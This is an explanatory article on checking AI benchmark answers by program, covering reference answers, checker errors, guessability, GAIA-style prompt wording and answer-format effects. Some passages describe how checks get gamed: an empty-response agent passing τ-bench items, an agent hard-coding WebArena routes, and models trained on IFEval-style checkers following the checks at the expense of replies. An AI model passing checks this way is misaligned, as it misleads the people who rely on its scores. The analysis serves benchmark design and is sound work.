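# Checking benchmark answers by program, and where it fails for open-ended and time-varying tasks

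## What it means to check an answer by program

Researchers and companies measure an AI system's abilities by setting it tasks and marking the results. A benchmark is a collection of such tasks, with rules for marking them, that different people can run on different systems. Each task is called an item, and may be a question, a programming problem or an errand on a website. Some items go to a language model, which reads the question and writes a reply, and others go to an agent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, defines an agent as a system that uses tools such as a web browser, works in a loop and decides for itself how to do a task.

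Many benchmarks use a checker, a program that decides whether a response passes. This works when someone can specify in advance, precisely enough for a program, what a correct result looks like. Most problems arise when this condition isn't met. Correct answers can take unexpected forms, the right answer to a question about the weather changes from day to day, and a good report on a company can be written in many ways.

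### One item from prompt to score

One example is a school arithmetic problem from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues commissioned from human writers for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people, and the task is to find how many each person gets. Four times 24 is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6, so 6 is the reference answer, the one the benchmark treats as correct.

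The other item is a task for an agent at an airline's service desk, like those in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). A customer wants to change a flight, but the ticket is basic economy, which the airline's policy does not allow to be changed. The agent has to refuse and offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. If the customer agrees, the reservations database should end up with the old booking cancelled and the new one in place.

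Both items pass through five steps: prompt, model run, extraction, comparison and score. The prompt for the arithmetic item is the question, usually with an instruction on how to format the answer. The airline agent receives a policy document and tools for reading and changing the database, and it talks to a customer played by a second language model. The second model works from a script that the agent is not given.

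The model then attempts each task. For the cookie problem, it writes a few lines of working and a number. As the airline agent, it exchanges messages with the customer and calls its tools, and each call that changes a booking alters the database in a predictable way. The conversation can take many turns and go differently every time.

Extraction means finding the final answer, the short part to be graded, in the model's response. In the arithmetic item, this may be whatever follows the words "Final Answer". In the airline item, the checker reads the database instead. This is a state check, which tests what the agent left behind, such as a database row or a file, rather than what it said. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains the reason with a similar case. An agent may finish by saying it has booked the flight, but what matters is whether the reservation exists in the database.

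The checker compares what it found with the reference. Comparing 6 with 6 is simple, but a checker often normalises answers first, removing differences that do not matter, such as commas or capital letters. For the airline, the final database must be identical to the reference database, so an extra change fails the item just as a missing one does. Yao and colleagues also test the conversation when the customer needs to be told something. In one of their shop tasks, the customer wants to know how much money two different options would save, and the agent's messages must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The result for the item is the product of two numbers, each 0 or 1, one for the database and one for the messages, so the agent passes only if both are 1.

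The final step is to compute the score, normally by averaging these verdicts over all items. Models respond differently to the same prompt from one run to the next, so builders often run each item several times and must then choose what to average. An agent that succeeds in 75% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in three attempts 98% of the time, but will succeed in all three only 42% of the time. The first measure is usually called pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work like airline customer service, where an agent needs to succeed consistently.

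### Establishing the reference, and comparing with it

Checking an answer involves two separate jobs, establishing the reference answer and comparing the response with it. A person, a program or a language model can do either. For the cookie problem, a teacher could write down 6 as the reference, a short script could compute 4 × 2 × 12 ÷ 16, or a language model could solve the problem and supply its result. The teacher could then read the responses, a program could test whether the response and the reference are identical strings, or a language model could decide whether they agree. A language model that does this comparison is called a model judge.

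In GSM8K and τ-bench, human writers or annotators settled what was right, and code does the comparing. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about current financial data, instead stores a small program with each question. A daily job runs the program against a professional data service to get that day's reference answer, with no person or language model involved. The agent replies in free text, and a model judge picks out the value the agent committed to and compares it with the reference under a matching rule fixed for the question. LiveSearch uses a model judge even though 106 of the 109 questions in use on 16 September 2026 had numbers for answers. In *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a test of agents that search the web, models do both jobs. A team of three model agents synthesises the questions from recent knowledge, and a judge model marks the responses.

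Calling a benchmark "automatically verified" doesn't specify whether a program produces the reference answers, compares replies with them, or both. Anyone with access to the data service could recompute LiveSearch's references, but its scores still depend on a model's reading of each reply, which Wang and colleagues list among their limitations. The two steps can also fail separately. Cobbe and colleagues had workers solve GSM8K's problems again and estimated that fewer than 2% contained errors serious enough to break them. Better string comparison can't fix an item whose stored answer is wrong. Even when the answer key is correct, a checker can fail by treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

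### Wrong verdicts, and right answers for wrong reasons

A checker makes a false rejection when it fails a correct response, and a false acceptance when it passes a wrong one. In the cookie example, a checker that accepts only the single character "6" will falsely reject "six", and one that accepts any reply containing a "6" will falsely accept "16".

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, define the corresponding rates (under the names false negative and false positive) in a way worth keeping in mind, because the two have different denominators. The false rejection rate, r, is the share of *correct* responses that fail. The false acceptance rate, p, is the share of *wrong* responses that pass. If a model is really right on a fraction a of the items, its measured score will on average be

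a(1 − r) + (1 − a)p.

A plausible score is poor evidence that a checker works. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and the checker rejects 10% of its correct responses, which is within the range the survey reports for rule-based checkers of mathematics. If the checker accepts no wrong responses, the score is 54%. If it also accepts 15% of wrong responses, the score returns to 60%, the model's true accuracy, even though 12 of every 100 verdicts are wrong.

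Wrong verdicts can be harder to identify when the task is done by an agent. Anthropic describes a flight-booking item in a successor to τ-bench where its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the item's writers had foreseen. The checker marked the attempt as a failure. Whether that was a false rejection depends on whether the builders meant to test serving the customer or following the policy as they understood it.

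*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case. Some of τ-bench's airline items involve an impossible request, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline items, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, passed 35%. The database comparison worked as designed, but the items allowed an agent to pass without reading any of the rules.

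A model can also reach the right answer by unsound reasoning. In the cookie problem, a model that ignores the dozens and the 16 people and adds four and two will also answer 6, and any checker that compares only final answers will pass it. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions in their data reached the correct answer by flawed reasoning. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether such a pass counts as a false acceptance depends on what the builder chooses to test. It is a correct pass if the builder wants to know whether the model gets sums right, but an error if the builder wants to know whether the model can reason.

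Checking the reasoning requires a different tool, usually a model judge. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) includes a prompt for a judge to go through a mathematical solution step by step and find the earliest flaw, whether a guess, a skipped step, or a logical or arithmetic error, even when the final answer is correct. Similarly, a τ-bench agent can leave the database in exactly the right state but break the rules on the way, for instance by processing a return before the customer confirms it. Yao and colleagues say that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for success.

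### Why builders want a program to do it

The most obvious reason to check answers by program is volume. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) sampled 200 programs for each of 164 programming problems, or 32,800 programs to mark for one configuration of one model. Running each of τ-bench's 165 items eight times produces 1,320 conversations. People could read some of these, but it would be slow and expensive, and they could not do it again every time a developer changed the model. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, describes automated benchmarks as a common instrument that may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

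The other advantage of a program is that its marking doesn't depend on personal judgement. Given the same response and reference, a well-built checker returns the same verdict no matter who runs it or when, and anyone who disputes the verdict can read the code. Only the marking is repeatable, since the model's responses still vary between runs. In Anthropic's comparison of grading methods, human judgement is the gold standard but is slow and expensive. Model judges can handle free-form work, but they vary from run to run, cost more than code and need calibrating against people. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid response departs from the expected pattern.

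Checking by program moves much of the human labour from marking responses to writing items. Comparing databases is fair only if each τ-bench item has exactly one acceptable final database, and a detail as small as an unspecified payment card can produce two. Yao and colleagues repeatedly rewrote the customers' scripts to remove such gaps. They ran a model on each shop item more than 40 times and examined every item with a low or zero success rate, in case the item was faulty.

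A subtler problem, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science raises, is that builders who decide to automate marking drift from what they set out to measure towards whatever a machine can score. The network advises making automation an explicit decision for each test and validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

### From matching words to inspecting databases

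The checkers in use today grew out of simpler ones for text. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a reading test with over 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, scored responses by exact match: a response passed if it was identical to any one of several human answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. People scored only 77% by this measure, mostly because of differences such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". Matching is nearly useless for code, since a vast number of differently written programs do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than right ones did, by a standard measure of overlapping text. Following earlier work on translating code, they used unit tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the output. Early benchmarks for agents had a similar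 problem, because they compared an agent's actions with a recorded sequence and so penalised any other route to the goal. *WebArena* (2023) instead tested whether the agent had achieved the goal on a set of self-hosted websites, and τ-bench applied the idea to databases a year later. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) still uses this method. Its agents build an on-screen form for the customer and then make the flight or hotel booking, and they are scored by exact match of the final database.

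Developers now use the same checkers to supply rewards when they train models, and the weakness appears there too. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) observes that such training mainly optimises for a correct final answer, not for the reasoning behind it.

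## Which tasks can be checked by program

A task must meet all four of these conditions to suit marking by program. A program must be able to recognise the right answers, and someone must be able to establish what is right by the time of marking. A guess must be unlikely to succeed, and reaching the answer must take the work that the test's builders want to measure.

### Four ways to fail

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes marking a response as deciding whether it belongs to the question's set of correct answers. If the set has one member, the checker can compare strings. A mathematical answer may have infinitely many equivalent forms, but a program that does algebra can usually check whether two forms are equal. Prose is harder to check because people can make the same point in more ways than anyone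 could list.

No simple program can decide whether a proof written in ordinary English is sound. Proving a known theorem would otherwise suit automatic checking, because mathematicians largely agree on which proofs are valid, a reference proof exists, nobody writes a proof by luck, and writing one takes exactly the reasoning being tested.

A checker doesn't need a stored answer if it can test for the property that makes an answer right. The eight queens puzzle, which asks for eight queens on a chessboard with none attacking another, has 92 solutions, so a checker that compared responses with only one of them would mark the other 91 wrong. *BeyondBench* (2025), a benchmark of generated puzzles, avoids this by using solver programs to find every valid solution.

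The answer may also not exist yet. Suppose a model is asked today how many votes the winner of next month's mayoral election will receive, to the nearest thousand. The question requires forecasting, a blind guess would probably miss, and a program could easily compare the reply with the official count, but only once the count is in. Questions about current weather or prices pose a related problem because their right answers keep changing. Even an answer that doesn't change can be hard to get right. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics run by the research organisation Epoch AI, but an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

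The question of whether a given 200-digit number is prime has a definite answer. Working it out takes a serious calculation, but a computer can do it quickly. The question's weakness as a benchmark item is that a model answering at random will be right half the time on a set with equal numbers of primes and non-primes.

Finally, a model may reach a right answer without using the ability being tested. In a test of web search, a question about who signed an obscure treaty can meet the other three conditions, but a model that remembers the name from its training doesn't need to search. Developers can also build knowledge of the test into an agent. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, point out that a table of stored answers could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks. They found a milder case on WebArena, the benchmark of self-hosted websites. STeP, then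 the leading agent, used hand-written procedures for particular WebArena tasks. To open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, it added "/user/" and the person's name to the web address. This reached the right page, but STeP's score was weak evidence of how it would perform on sites its developers had never seen.

### When checking is easier than solving

A Sudoku is a partly filled nine-by-nine grid, to be completed so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Solving a hard one can mean trying and abandoning many candidates. A program can check a finished grid without a stored solution, by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once and that the printed digits have not changed.

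In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei calls this gap the asymmetry of verification. He observes that people can widen it by preparing in advance. An answer key makes the final answer to a competition problem trivial to check, and good test cases remove the need to read code line by line. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would settle many replies, but someone would still have to look up a lesser-known name.

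Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers prefer to build benchmarks from tasks they can check. Tasks that are hard to check would rarely appear among solved benchmarks, even if AI had become good at them.

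The asymmetry shrinks or reverses in some of Wei's other examples. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli benefits people would take years, far longer than proposing it.

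Someone building a test can use the 900-digit sum because a computer can do the addition instantly. The builder needs checking to be fast, but it doesn't have to be faster than solving the problem. The diet question doesn't work as an item because no program can judge the answer.

The asymmetry between finding an answer and checking it is most useful when nobody knows the answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a collection of unsolved mathematical problems, 14 in its pilot version, chosen so that a program can check a proposed solution. One is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry. Mathematicians had tried and failed to find one when the pilot appeared, but a computer can quickly test any candidate. If a problem requires a construction that works for every positive integer, the checker runs the model's algorithm on a selection of large integers,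 because it cannot try them all. Success is strong evidence of a general solution, but not proof.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the need for a checker biases the collection towards concrete objects and away from activities such as building theories. *OEIS Open* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of open conjectures, goes further and argues that the vast majority of open problems require proving a general statement, so they have no checkable object.

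Formal proofs can avoid this problem. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or model writes the proof in a precise language and a program checks every step. Epoch AI decided not to use Lean for its pilot, partly because much of mathematics had not yet been translated into it and partly because models might exploit undiscovered bugs. It has since adopted Lean for another benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), in which AI systems try to prove or disprove 68 conjectures, all of them open as of August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem.

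### Questions written backwards

Builders can also make questions that are hard to answer but easy to check by starting from the answer. Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025), in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, describe how this works in BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions for agents that search the web. The writer picks a person, place or thing, chooses several facts that together identify it, and asks for whatever fits them all. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant, and an actor whose father spent more than three decades in law enforcement. Someone with only the clues may have to look through hundreds of series, but anyone given the title can check it by looking up the cast. To keep the questions hard, the writers made sure that another person could not answer them within ten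 minutes and that the models they tried also failed.

*K-BrowseComp* (2026) applies the same principle to 300 questions about Korea. In mathematics, *ReverseMath* (2026) hides a value and asks the model to recover it, so the answer to each generated problem is known from the start.

Writing a question backwards from its reference answer guarantees that the answer fits the clues, but other answers may fit them too. Before accepting a problem, ReverseMath asks a language model either to solve it or to report that it has several answers or reveals the hidden value. LiveBrowseComp, a more recent search benchmark, used several models to propose rival answers to each question and had people check whether any of them met all the clues.

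A model may also know enough to answer without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions within four tries without search tools. When the researchers gave it a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer, its success rate fell to 8.0%. They conclude that agents often use the web to confirm an answer they have already thought of. The model may have memorised the questions, but broad general knowledge could produce the same result. BrowseComp's answers are still easy to check, but a correct answer is poor evidence that the model found it by searching.

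LiveBrowseComp tries to restore the need to search by making each of its 335 questions depend on an obscure fact published within the previous 90 days. No agent reached 2% without tools. With tools, agents scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, though human searchers needed about as much effort on both. The need to search is temporary, because later models may learn those facts in training.

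### What a guess is worth

Multiple choice makes checking easy by reducing the response to a letter, but it also makes guessing easy. Suppose someone knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest. A quarter of the guesses succeed, adding 10 points, so the expected score is 70%. More generally, someone who knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses among *n* options scores

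k + (1 − k)/n.

Repeated attempts make a correct guess more likely. An agent that makes four independent blind guesses at a four-option question has about a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of being right at least once. If it can see after each try whether it was wrong, it can rule out options and is certain to succeed by the fourth try.

If the answer is instead a whole number from 100 to 999, one blind guess has a 1 in 900 chance of being correct. The person who knows 60% now scores 60.04%, and four guesses at a question they don't know include the correct answer about 0.4% of the time. Numeric answers are this hard to guess only if the plausible range is wide. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) sorts 7,399 mathematics problems by the form of their answers, and 24% have small whole numbers as answers. For these problems, a random guess of the same form is correct 4.76% of the time, so at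 least one of four independent guesses is correct about 18% of the time.

Real guesses are rarely blind, however, and badly written options can give the answer away. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On MMLU, a widely used four-option exam benchmark, it scored 39%, against 25% by chance. MMLU-Pro increased the number of options from four to ten by adding wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo. This cut the chance score to 10%, but the trained model scored 41%, presumably because the generated options differed from the correct ones in ways it could learn. A model that can also see the question may not exploit these differences. But when Chandak and colleagues compared multiple-choice marks with free-answer marks on the same mathematics problems, the two agreed poorly, and in 85% of the disagreements multiple choice gave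 a pass it should not have given.

### Answers that resist guessing

FrontierMath is designed to prevent informed guesses as well as blind ones. Its rule of thumb, as summarised by the reference site systems-analysis.ru, is that a solver should have less than about a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing most of the work. A problem that asks for the limit of a sequence might fail this test, even though infinitely many answers are possible, because a solver could compute the first few terms, see them approach 2 and guess 2. A large integer that depends on every step of the argument is a safer answer. The model submits its answer as a short Python function, which can run for up to 30 seconds and often returns an integer or an algebraic expression.

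FrontierMath problems vary greatly in how well they resist guessing, according to one of the problem writers in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay from early 2025. The writer says that resistance to guessing was a critical constraint in their own work.

The essay's author, a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist, raises a different objection. While helping to select problems for competitions with numerical answers, the author found it surprisingly hard to make creative ones. The author suspected that many FrontierMath problems needed careful calculation more than new ideas, which would explain why a model of the time could solve 32% of them but struggled with school competition problems that required proofs.

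*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Olympiad-level short-answer problems and proofs. GPT-5 answered 65.6% of 400 short-answer problems correctly but earned only 20.0% of the available points on 30 hard proofs. The gap is partly because the proof problems are harder, but GPT-5 still earned only 59.0% on an easier set of proofs. The gap may also be closing, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the difference between judging a proof correctly and justifying the judgement is smaller for the best and largest models.

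### What a program can see in each kind of task

Every family of tasks leaves something outside the checker's view.

| Task family | What a program checks | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-form mathematics | Whether the number or formula equals the reference | The reasoning behind it |
| Factual lookup | Whether the name, date or figure matches | Whether the model searched, remembered or guessed |
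| Constraint puzzles | Whether the solution obeys every rule | How the model found it |
| Code | Whether the program behaves correctly on chosen inputs | Other inputs, and how easily people can read and maintain it |
| System changes | Whether the database or files end up as required | Rules broken on the way, and changes where the checker does not look |
| Formal proofs | Whether every step follows | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |
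| Countable instructions | Word limits, required phrases, format | Whether the text does its job |
| Advice | Very little, such as the presence of a required warning | Whether it suits the person, and what happens if they follow it |
| Reports | Individual figures, dates and quotations | The choice of material, and the soundness of the judgement |
| Design | Measurable limits, such as size, cost or simulated strength | Whether people find it useful or attractive |
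| Research | A measurable result, such as a faster program | Whether the question mattered and the explanation is right |

A program that checks countable instructions can miss much else about a reply. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built on 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check, such as writing 450 to 500 words or putting the whole reply in a particular data format. The checks are reliable because they ignore meaning, so a reply that repeated one word 470 times would satisfy the word limit, whatever the user had asked for.

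Models soon did well on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had fitted the models too closely to its 25 kinds of instruction. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new kinds, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They also trained models with checkers of this type as rewards. One model's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, which tests the general quality of replies, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe that repeats no word, models trained this way tend to follow the rule even when it makes the recipe worse.

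*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) includes the main task in the score. Its benchmark asks for a document on a given topic and attaches requirements to individual sections. In a section on the history of the ice hockey world championships, for example, a program can check whether the word "tournament" appears three times, while a model judge decides whether the text traces the championships back to the first official event. A well-formatted document with no substance scores close to zero. But the judge's verdicts only partly match those of human annotators (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement), so covering more of the task makes the marking less reliable.

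## Writing a prompt that has one checkable answer

Even a task that suits checking by program can be impossible to mark fairly if its wording allows two right answers, or one right answer in several forms. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) describe in unusual detail how they tried to prevent this in GAIA, a benchmark of 466 questions for general assistants that can browse the web, read files and run code. Answering a question may take many steps, but the answer is a name, a number or a short list. Mialon and colleagues report that most of the work of writing the questions went into making sure each had only one correct answer.

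### From a request to a question

A user might ask an assistant, "How big are the biggest lakes in Finland?" Many replies would satisfy the user, but a program can check replies only if there is a single correct answer, so the benchmark builder must first state which quantity to report. "Biggest" could refer to area, depth or volume, and the user has not said how many lakes to include. The builder can resolve both ambiguities by asking for the three lakes with the largest surface area, and for their combined area.

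Even a careful question can leave a quantity ambiguous. One GAIA question shows a pint of ice cream and asks how many per cent its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard. Against a standard of 10%, ice cream with 14.6% butterfat is above the standard by 4.6 percentage points, or by 46% in relative terms.

The builder then names the source and its version, because reference works differ and change over time. The ice cream question specifies the standard as Wikipedia reported it in 2020, but an exact date would be safer because a page can change within a year. GAIA's instructions required question writers to choose sources that were unlikely to disappear and answers that would not change with time. The writers also had to check that the answer did not appear online in plain text and, under a later rule, that the website allowed automated access. Attaching the source as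 a file avoids most of these problems, and some GAIA questions come with a spreadsheet or an image.

Disputed terms need a definition. Some sources count Saimaa, in south-eastern Finland, as one lake and others as a chain of connected lakes, so the prompt has to specify which count to use. A GAIA question about a clinical trial asks for the "actual enrollment count" on a US government website. The word "actual" matters because researchers register a planned number of patients before a trial starts and may recruit more or fewer.

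The prompt should also state the unit and the rounding. GAIA's question about a fast-food chain's sales requires an answer in US dollars with two decimal places. Rounding removes small differences between methods of calculation, except near a rounding boundary. To one decimal place, 4.649 becomes 4.6 and 4.651 becomes 4.7, so a builder should avoid answers this close to a boundary.

If the answer is a list, the prompt also has to specify the order of the entries and the separator between them. One GAIA question asks for the colour of the object that hides James Bond at the end of *Goldfinger*, with multiple colours listed alphabetically and separated by commas. Without that instruction, "white, orange" would be as correct as the reference answer, "orange, white". A checker could ignore the order instead, unless the order is part of the answer, as in a ranking.

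After these steps, the lake question might grow from eight words to 46 and read: "Using the attached table, which three Finnish lakes have the largest surface area, counting Saimaa as one lake, and what is their combined area in square kilometres, rounded to the nearest whole number? List the lakes from largest to smallest, then the area, separated by semicolons."

### An astronaut question, clause by clause

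In one of GAIA's hardest questions, nearly every clause rules out a different misunderstanding. The question starts from a picture on a NASA website. The solver has to identify an astronaut in the picture, find the astronaut's recruit group, and work out which member of that group spent the least time in space.

| Clause | Ambiguity it removes |
|---|---|
| NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006 | NASA publishes a new picture every day |
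| The astronaut who appears much smaller | The picture shows two astronauts, who may belong to different groups |
| Members of the same NASA Astronaut Group | "Colleagues" could mean a crew, or everyone at NASA |
| As of August 2023 | Later flights or corrections could change the totals |
| Least time in space, in minutes | "Least experienced" could mean the fewest flights, and sources may give days or hours |
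| Rounded to the nearest minute | Some records include seconds |
| Excluding anyone who spent no time in space | An astronaut who never flew would otherwise be the answer, with zero minutes |
| Last name only | Sources differ on first names, initials and nicknames |
| Name and number separated by a semicolon | A comma could be confused with one inside the number |
| Commas as thousands separators | Solvers could write the same number in several ways |

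The question still doesn't specify a source for the flight times or whether they are measured from launch or from the edge of space. These choices could change the answer by a few minutes, and the reference answer is exact to the minute.

The reference answer, "White; 5876", also breaks the question's last instruction because it has no comma. It follows GAIA's general rule against commas in numbers, but that rule doesn't apply when a question specifies otherwise, as this one does. A checker that removes commas from numbers would pass both forms. One that splits lists at every comma would treat "5,876" as two entries and fail a solver who had followed the instructions. Each formatting clause removes an ambiguity but gives the question's writer another chance to make a mistake.

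### Where the answer goes

The checker also has to find the final answer in the response. With every question, GAIA instructs the model to report its thoughts and then finish with "FINAL ANSWER:" and the answer. The answer can be a number, a string of as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list. Numbers should have no commas and no units such as dollar or per cent signs, and strings should have no articles or abbreviations. Each entry in a list follows the rules for its type.

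The type of the reference answer determines which differences the checker ignores. GPT-4's answer to the fast-food question passed even though it had a dollar sign and the reference answer did not. For strings, the model is told in advance not to use abbreviations, so it should write "Saint Petersburg" rather than "St. Petersburg".

A marked final line like GAIA's works in any kind of text and is easy for people to read. *SPOT* (2026), a study of ways to make reasoning more efficient, uses one for multiple-choice science questions, where the last line must consist of "Answer:" and a letter from A to D. This format is less suitable for answers that need several lines.

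Mathematics benchmarks often ask for the answer in a box instead, written `\boxed{6}` in the typesetting language LaTeX. The braces show where the answer starts and ends, which helps with long formulas. Some models trained for mathematics produce the box without being told, but the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and general-purpose Qwen models in *CoRE* (2026), a paper on a training method, scored near zero without an explicit instruction. The prompt in the geometry benchmark *DynaSolidGeo* (2025) requires the box to be on the last line, with no variable names or equals signs inside it, and includes a worked example. Models from the GLM family still used their own markers, so the researchers wrote a separate extraction rule for them.

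The third common convention is JSON, a text format that stores values under names, as in `{"answer": 6}`. A schema lists the names that must appear and the type of value each must hold. JSON is most useful when an answer has several parts. With one field for the astronaut's name and another for the minutes, the question would not need a semicolon, and a comma in the number could not split the list. In the benchmark *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), agents apply tax, procurement and other rules to cases spread over many files and submit their work as JSON.

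### How the format changes the score

A strict checker can make a formatting habit look like a lack of ability. In Ariel, Hadad and colleagues' *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), the prompt asked a Qwen model with 125 billion parameters to box its answers to GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, but the model usually gave the bare answer. Strict scoring could not read the 31,129 of 38,251 replies that left out the box. The researchers also used a lenient method that accepted correct answers in the wrong format. Human raters examined 215 replies from other runs that only the lenient method had passed, and judged 98.1% of them correct.

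Formatting can also distort comparisons over time, because a model may improve its score just by learning where to put the answer. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) tests for this by comparing its training method with one that rewards only the correct format. The paper's method generally did better, so formatting alone was unlikely to explain its gains.

A harder problem is that a required format may make the model reason worse. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models 100 hard competition problems under several sets of instructions. One briefly asked the model to think step by step. Another gave a long JSON schema with fields for known values, the approach, each step and its verification, and the final answer. A third asked for the same content in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of JSON from that of a longer prompt. The table shows the percentage of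 correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Short request | Detailed prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Much of Haiku's loss was due to a length limit. Under the JSON schema, 49% of its replies were cut off at the limit of 2,048 tokens (word pieces). With a limit of 8,192, its accuracy recovered to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and raising it hardly helped. Fan suggests that keeping track of brackets and fields competes with reasoning, and that stronger models have capacity to spare. The evidence for stronger models is less reliable than the table suggests, because two later runs of Sonnet with the long schema scored only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes this to changes in the provider's service.

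Even a short JSON schema can lower accuracy. When Fan asked for a JSON object containing only the answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 56.3% to 17.0%, because the format left no room to work through the problem. Adding a single field for reasoning raised accuracy to 58.7%. A builder who wants to test reasoning should therefore ask for the answer alone only if the model can reason separately before it replies.

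In *The Format Tax* (2026), Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic problems, comparing free-form replies with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The six models with freely downloadable weights lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points on average when the prompt asked for a format. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, gained slightly. In the mathematics tests, rule-based extraction at first exaggerated the losses because it missed correct answers inside the markup, so the researchers switched to a model judge. Studies that rely on a strict checker may therefore count some correct answers as reasoning failures.

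#### Requesting a format and enforcing it

Builders can also force a model to follow a format. At each step, the software running the model blocks every token that would break the rules. Lee and colleagues found that this enforcement lowered the downloadable models' scores by another 1.6 points on average, less than the 3.9-point drop from asking for the format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on 200 GSM8K problems. Asking for JSON made little difference or helped, but enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

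Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement does no harm by itself. Their proof takes the model's reasoning as fixed and looks only at the final answer. Blocking some tokens makes the remaining ones more likely. If the correct answer obeys the format and the model would have given it with probability P, its probability under enforcement is

P / Z,

where Z is the product, over each step of the correct answer, of the probability that the model gave to permitted tokens. Z cannot be greater than 1, so the probability of the correct answer cannot fall. If P is 60% and Z is 0.75, for example, it rises to 80%. In tests that kept the prompt and the expected format the same, enforcement matched or improved the accuracy of their models.

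The proof doesn't cover a model that has to reason inside the format. A model that is only asked for JSON can write out its reasoning first, but if the format is enforced from the first token, the model has to fit any reasoning into a JSON field. This may explain some of the loss in *Inference for Reasoning Models*. The studies used different models, schemas and problems, so a builder can't take a single figure from them to subtract from a score.

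Nguyen and colleagues also restricted the content of answers. For instance, when the task was to join the last letters of four names, the answer had to be exactly four letters. Such restrictions improved accuracy by up to 17.4%, partly by turning wrong answers into right ones. They are useful in a product, but in a benchmark they help the model with the task, so scores with and without them are not comparable.

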